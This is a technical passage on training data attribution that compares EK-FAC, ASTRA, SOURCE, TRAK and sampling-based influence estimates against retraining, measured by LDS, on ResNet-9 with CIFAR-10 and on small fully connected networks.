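Most evidence on whether the scores are accurate comes from other architectures. Liu, Zhou and colleagues evaluated dattri-LLM's accuracy on the transformers GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B, and Hu and colleagues tested GraSS on networks without recurrence. Good results on those models are weak evidence of accuracy on an LSTM, where K-FAC-expand can miss most of the curvature of a slow unit. A small LSTM would be a good place to start because it takes little compute to train. One could retrain it hundreds of times and compare the LDS of K-FAC-expand, EK-FAC and the chain on the same subsets.

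## ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10: testing the scores against retraining

Influence scores for convolutional image classifiers, unlike those for recurrent networks, have been tested against retraining on a large scale. In July 2025, Wang and colleagues compared influence scores with the results of retraining ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on photographs from CIFAR-10. EK-FAC had an LDS of only about 0.25. The LDS was about 0.6 with a more accurate inverse of the curvature matrix and scores averaged over several trained networks.

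The training set was 3,072 images from CIFAR-10, and 100 test images served as queries. Wang and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each, 5,000 in total. Each run made 25 passes over its half in batches of 512. They tried to predict the output −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This output is 0 when p is 0.5 and −2.2 when p is 0.9.

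Both sets of scores include only influence through the linear and convolutional layers, the only kinds that the Kronfluence library supports, so they leave out any influence through normalisation parameters. This may limit how well either set can match retraining, but it can't explain the difference between them.

### From EK-FAC to the exact damped inverse

Wang and colleagues call their more accurate method ASTRA. It looks for the vector θ that solves (G + λI)θ = q, where q is the query gradient. The standard iterative way to do this repeats

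θ ← θ − α[(G + λI)θ − q]

with a small step size α. The bracket is the remaining error, so θ stops changing once it solves the equation. These are Neumann iterations, after the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, and LiSSA is a version that averages several runs. Software can compute Gθ by automatic differentiation on a random batch of training images, without ever building G.

Curvature varies so much between directions that convergence can be slow. Suppose the damped curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.02 in another. The step size has to stay below 1/10 to be safe in the steep direction. With α = 0.05, the error in that direction halves at every step, but the error in the flat direction shrinks by only 0.1% per step. Starting from zero, getting within 1% of the answer in the flat direction takes about 4,600 steps.

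ASTRA multiplies the bracket by EK-FAC's inverse:

θ ← θ − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)θ − q]

where P is EK-FAC's estimate of G. In the same example, suppose EK-FAC puts the damped curvatures at 5 and 0.04, wrong by a factor of two in each direction. The rescaled curvatures are then 10/5 = 2 and 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, which are close enough for one step size to suit both. Starting from EK-FAC's own answer with α = 0.4, both directions come within 1% after 18 steps.

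The bracket is zero only at the exact solution, whatever P is. A poor P slows convergence, or makes the iterations unstable if the step size is too large, but it doesn't change the solution. Automatic differentiation handles any differentiable layer, and the product Gθ it computes includes the cross-terms between positions in a convolution and the curvature between layers. The method could therefore cover normalisation scales or recurrent weights, although some of these would need a simpler preconditioner, such as a diagonal matrix.

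The result is one full matrix Q per layer, so the formula Σ_t g_tᵀQa_t still gives the score of each training image. But every query needs its own iterations. For ResNet-9, Wang and colleagues used 200 iterations with batches of 128, or 25,600 image evaluations per query, which is more than eight passes over the 3,072 training images. The number of evaluations doesn't have to grow with the dataset, so the same number would be about half a pass over 50,000 images.

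It is unclear from the published settings how close the ResNet-9 runs came to the exact inverse. The listed step size is 0.01λ, or 0.00014, halved every 50 steps, with a momentum of 0.9. With these settings, the update above would close only about an eighth of the gap in a direction where the rescaled curvature is 1, and more where EK-FAC underestimates the curvature. The code may scale the update differently, since ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations in a separate experiment with a step size of 0.01. That step size worked on all four datasets in the experiment, while the best one for plain Neumann iterations ranged from 0.01 to 1.

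### Stopping early acts as damping

Plain Neumann iterations converge slowly, which is a reason to stop them early. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. In the example with curvatures 10 and 0.02, stopping after 200 steps is like adding 0.1, five times the damped curvature of the flat direction, and it reduces the multiplier in that direction from 50 to about 9.

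To find out how much this matters, they split the solution by curvature, using EK-FAC's eigenvectors, and computed the LDS from the high-curvature part alone. It was clearly lower. As plain iterations continued, the high-curvature directions converged early, and the LDS kept rising while the low-curvature ones were still converging. Both networks in this experiment were fully connected, so saying that low-curvature directions matter as much in ResNet-9 is an extrapolation.

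Training a network is also an iterative process that stops early. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, build an attribution method called SOURCE on this fact. Each time a training example appears in a batch, it moves the weights a little, and every later step changes what is left of that movement. Differentiating through all the steps would give the example's effect on the final weights, but it requires storing the whole training run. SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Over K steps with learning rate η, the inverse curvature 1/σ then becomes

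(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ

This is close to the damped inverse 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK). For η = 0.1 and K = 100, the formula gives 9.95 at σ = 0.001 and 1.00 at σ = 1, while the damped inverse gives 9.90 and 0.91. They differ more at σ = 0.1, where the values are 6.3 and 5.0. So an ordinary damped influence function is approximately SOURCE with a single segment, and the length of training determines the damping value, which people otherwise tune by hand.

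With several segments, SOURCE also multiplies the effect of an early example by exp(−ηKσ) for each later segment. If ηK is 10, a later segment removes almost all of the effect in a direction with σ = 1 and keeps 99% of it in a direction with σ = 0.001. This suits networks that have not converged or were trained in several stages. Bae and colleagues use six saved checkpoints, so the method takes about six times as much compute as influence functions with EK-FAC.

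Wang and colleagues calculated the damping with this formula, averaging over three segments. This gave 0.014 for ResNet-9, which they used for both EK-FAC and ASTRA.

### A larger gain than on fully connected networks

ASTRA's LDS of 0.6 on ResNet-9 comes from an ensemble, which averages influence scores over networks trained with different random seeds. With single networks, its LDS was around 0.5 in many of the seven settings Wang and colleagues tried. Five of the seven used fully connected networks, on handwritten digits, clothing images or tables of measurements. ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost every setting, by an especially large margin on ResNet-9.

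Averaging over networks reduces errors that differ from one network to the next, but not errors that all of them share. Suppose the shared and the varying errors each have three times the variance of the true effects. The correlation with the truth is then 0.38 for one network and 0.48 for an average of ten. Without the shared error, averaging ten networks would raise the correlation from 0.50 to 0.88. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that ensembling helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. Because of that difference, the gap between the two methods on single networks is probably smaller than the 0.35 between the headline figures.

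Wang and colleagues also tested SOURCE, TRAK and TracIn, which adds up dot products between training and query gradients at several checkpoints and uses no curvature matrix. ASTRA generally scored higher than TRAK and TracIn. SOURCE takes the course of training into account but normally relies on EK-FAC for its curvature. It had the same weakness as EK-FAC on ResNet-9 until they used ASTRA's inverse instead, so following the course of training evidently doesn't make up for an inaccurate curvature matrix.

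TRAK worked best with gradients projected to 512 numbers, out of sizes tried between 128 and 20,480. This is surprisingly small, since larger projections preserve dot products better. The likely reason is the small dataset. TRAK estimates curvature from one gradient per image, so with 3,072 images the curvature matrix cannot have a rank above 3,072, and the estimate becomes unreliable at projection sizes well below that.

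### Is convolution the cause?

Wang and colleagues attribute the large gain on ResNet-9 to the two extra assumptions K-FAC makes for convolutions (spatial homogeneity and uncorrelated output gradients). The explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

The experiment isolates the effect of the inverse well, because EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same layers and damping, and Wang and colleagues judged both against the same retrained networks. But ASTRA corrects everything that EK-FAC gets wrong at once, including the missing curvature between layers and the assumption that inputs and output gradients are independent. Both of these errors also occur in fully connected networks.

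EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction also restores the cross-terms between positions, as long as the code sums over positions before squaring. In that case, the convolutional assumptions can affect the scores only by producing the wrong eigenvectors. The explanation therefore requires these eigenvectors to be much less accurate in ResNet-9 than in a fully connected network, which Wang and colleagues don't measure.

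The networks also differ in how well the data determine their weights. With ten classes, each image adds at most nine to the rank of G, so the rank is at most 27,648 for 3,072 images. In a ResNet-9 with two million weights, G therefore has curvature in at most 1.4% of the directions. The fully connected network for handwritten digits had about 567,000 weights and 6,144 training images, so its limit was nearly 10%. EK-FAC gets the total curvature of each layer about right but usually spreads it over far more directions than the true matrix does. This error could be larger in ResNet-9 even if convolutions satisfied every assumption behind EK-FAC.

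The comparison between EK-FAC and ASTRA is further complicated by damping, which can partly compensate for errors in the curvature, so EK-FAC might do better with a different damping value from ASTRA's. Standard versions of ResNet-9 also contain batch normalisation, which makes the effective damping depend on the length of each filter. If the gradients treat the stored batch statistics as constants, ASTRA gives a more accurate inverse only for the curvature of that simplified network.

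Ablations could separate most of these causes without training new networks. The first would run ASTRA's iterations one layer at a time, ignoring curvature between layers. If the LDS stayed near 0.6, EK-FAC's error would come from within the layers. If it fell most of the way to 0.25, convolution would not be the main cause. Taking EK-FAC's eigenvectors from K-FAC-reduce instead of K-FAC-expand would show how much the treatment of positions matters, and trying a range of damping values would show how much of the gap EK-FAC could close without ASTRA's iterations.

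Ruling out the dataset and batch normalisation would also require retraining a fully connected network on the same 3,072 photographs and a ResNet-9 with GroupNorm.

### The cost of each approximation

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, ran this kind of ablation on fully connected networks. They excluded convolutional networks and transformers, noting that weight sharing gives those a different curvature structure. They used 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8×8 pixels, and networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They went from the Hessian to K-FAC in four steps and measured the LDS after each step, using about 5,000 retrained networks per setting.

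The table is for a network eight layers deep and 16 units wide. For each step, it gives that step's share of the total curvature error and of the total drop in LDS.

| Approximation | 10 epochs: error | 10 epochs: LDS loss | 100 epochs: error | 100 epochs: LDS loss | 1,000 epochs: error | 1,000 epochs: LDS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the Hessian with G | 4% | 72% | 3% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
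| Dropping curvature between layers | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| Using EK-FAC within layers | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

The size of an error in the curvature matrix is a poor guide to its effect on the scores. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G caused 4% of the error but 72% of the loss in LDS. The abstract of *Better Hessians Matter* attributes most of the error and most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's eigenvalues. Its tables show that the eigenvalues account for most of the error in most settings, but for no more than 46% of the lost LDS in any setting.

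EK-FAC avoids the loss in the last row. After 1,000 epochs, about three-quarters of the LDS that it still lost came from ignoring curvature between layers. The methods' scores were close together by then, so the total loss was small. But curvature between layers grew stronger with depth, and ResNet-9 is about as deep as this network, so ignoring that curvature is a serious alternative to Wang and colleagues' explanation.

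Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded every eigenvalue below 0.0001. This removes the flattest directions, which Wang and colleagues found important. Hong and colleagues did not test other thresholds, which could change the shares in the table considerably.

### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* estimates influence without the curvature matrix. Its method runs gradient descent from the trained weights, adding random noise and a pull back towards those weights. It records the loss of every training and query image as the weights change. The influence of a training image on a query is the covariance of their losses.

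The one-dimensional case shows why this works. If the loss has curvature h and the pull has strength λ, the weight has variance 1/(h + λ). Two losses with slopes g and g' then have covariance gg'/(h + λ), which is the damped influence score. In a real network the covariance also includes higher-order effects. The method needs no per-example gradients and works for any differentiable layer, so it could include the scales and shifts that EK-FAC leaves out.

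On ResNet-9 and CIFAR-10, it scored about the same as EK-FAC, slightly better when the retraining sets were small and slightly worse when they were large. Both beat TRAK (used here with a single network) and plain gradient dot products. EK-FAC was about five times faster.

If the Kronecker approximation were the main obstacle on convolutional networks, a method without it might have been expected to win clearly, but sampling errors may have offset the advantage. The experiment used only 400 draws of about two million weights, and successive draws resemble one another. Poor sampling may also explain a worse result on a small language model, where the method's best LDS after a wide search over settings was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC.

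The ResNet-9 scores are also not comparable with Wang and colleagues', because the two tests differ in almost every detail.

| | Wang and colleagues | *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 3,072 images | 47,500 images |
| Queries | 100 | 10,000 |
| Networks per subset | 50 | 1, with the whole experiment repeated five times |
| Epochs for the attributed network | 25 | 8 |
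| Epochs for the retrained networks | 25 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | Across subsets, for each query | Across queries, for each subset |
| EK-FAC damping | 0.014 | 0.00000001 |

It matters most whether the correlation is computed across queries or across subsets. Suppose an easy query has a loss of 0.1 after training on one subset and 0.2 after training on another, while a hard query has losses of 2.0 and 1.9. A method that always predicts a higher loss for the hard query gets a perfect correlation within each subset, even if it is wrong about which subset gives either query the lower loss. Wang and colleagues' version measures whether a method can predict which subset is better for a given query. Retraining for one epoch instead of eight adds another mismatch, since influence on a briefly trained network may differ from influence on the finished one.

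The scores also varied substantially between the five repetitions, but the different methods' scores rose and fell together. This suggests that the variation came from noise in the retrained networks, which is unsurprising with only one network per subset.

LoGra's near-match with EK-FAC on ResNet-9 also needs careful interpretation. It is a modest achievement because, according to Wang and colleagues, the LoGra and SOURCE experiments had both already shown that EK-FAC performs poorly on convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues report an LDS of about 0.47 for TRAK, but they used an ensemble on two-class CIFAR images, so their result does not show that TRAK would beat EK-FAC on Wang and colleagues' task.

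### Are influence functions fragile?

Basu, Pope and Feizi argued in 2021 that influence functions are fragile in deep networks. They found that the scores could disagree with leave-one-out retraining and depended on the network's depth, its regularisation and the choice of query. Many people took this as a reason to distrust the whole approach.

Later work attributed much of the disagreement to the test. Hong and colleagues cite a 2023 reply by Epifano and others that traces part of the effect to the design of the evaluation. The 2022 paper by Bae, Ng and colleagues had already shown that influence functions measure a more local effect than retraining from scratch does. It also listed an inaccurate solver as a possible source of error, but did not establish how much this contributed.

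ASTRA supplies some of that missing evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that influence functions with LiSSA did worse than plain gradient dot products in some published comparisons. Stopping LiSSA's iteration too early or choosing a bad step size could produce such a result even if the influence formula is sound. On ResNet-9, someone who had tried only EK-FAC would have concluded that influence functions hardly work on convolutional networks.

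Wang and colleagues removed half of the training set at a time and averaged over 50 networks, so the scores may still be as unreliable for a single network and a single deleted image as Basu, Pope and Feizi found. On clothing images, a more accurate inverse helped much more once Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over several networks, which suggests that randomness in training had been the larger problem there.
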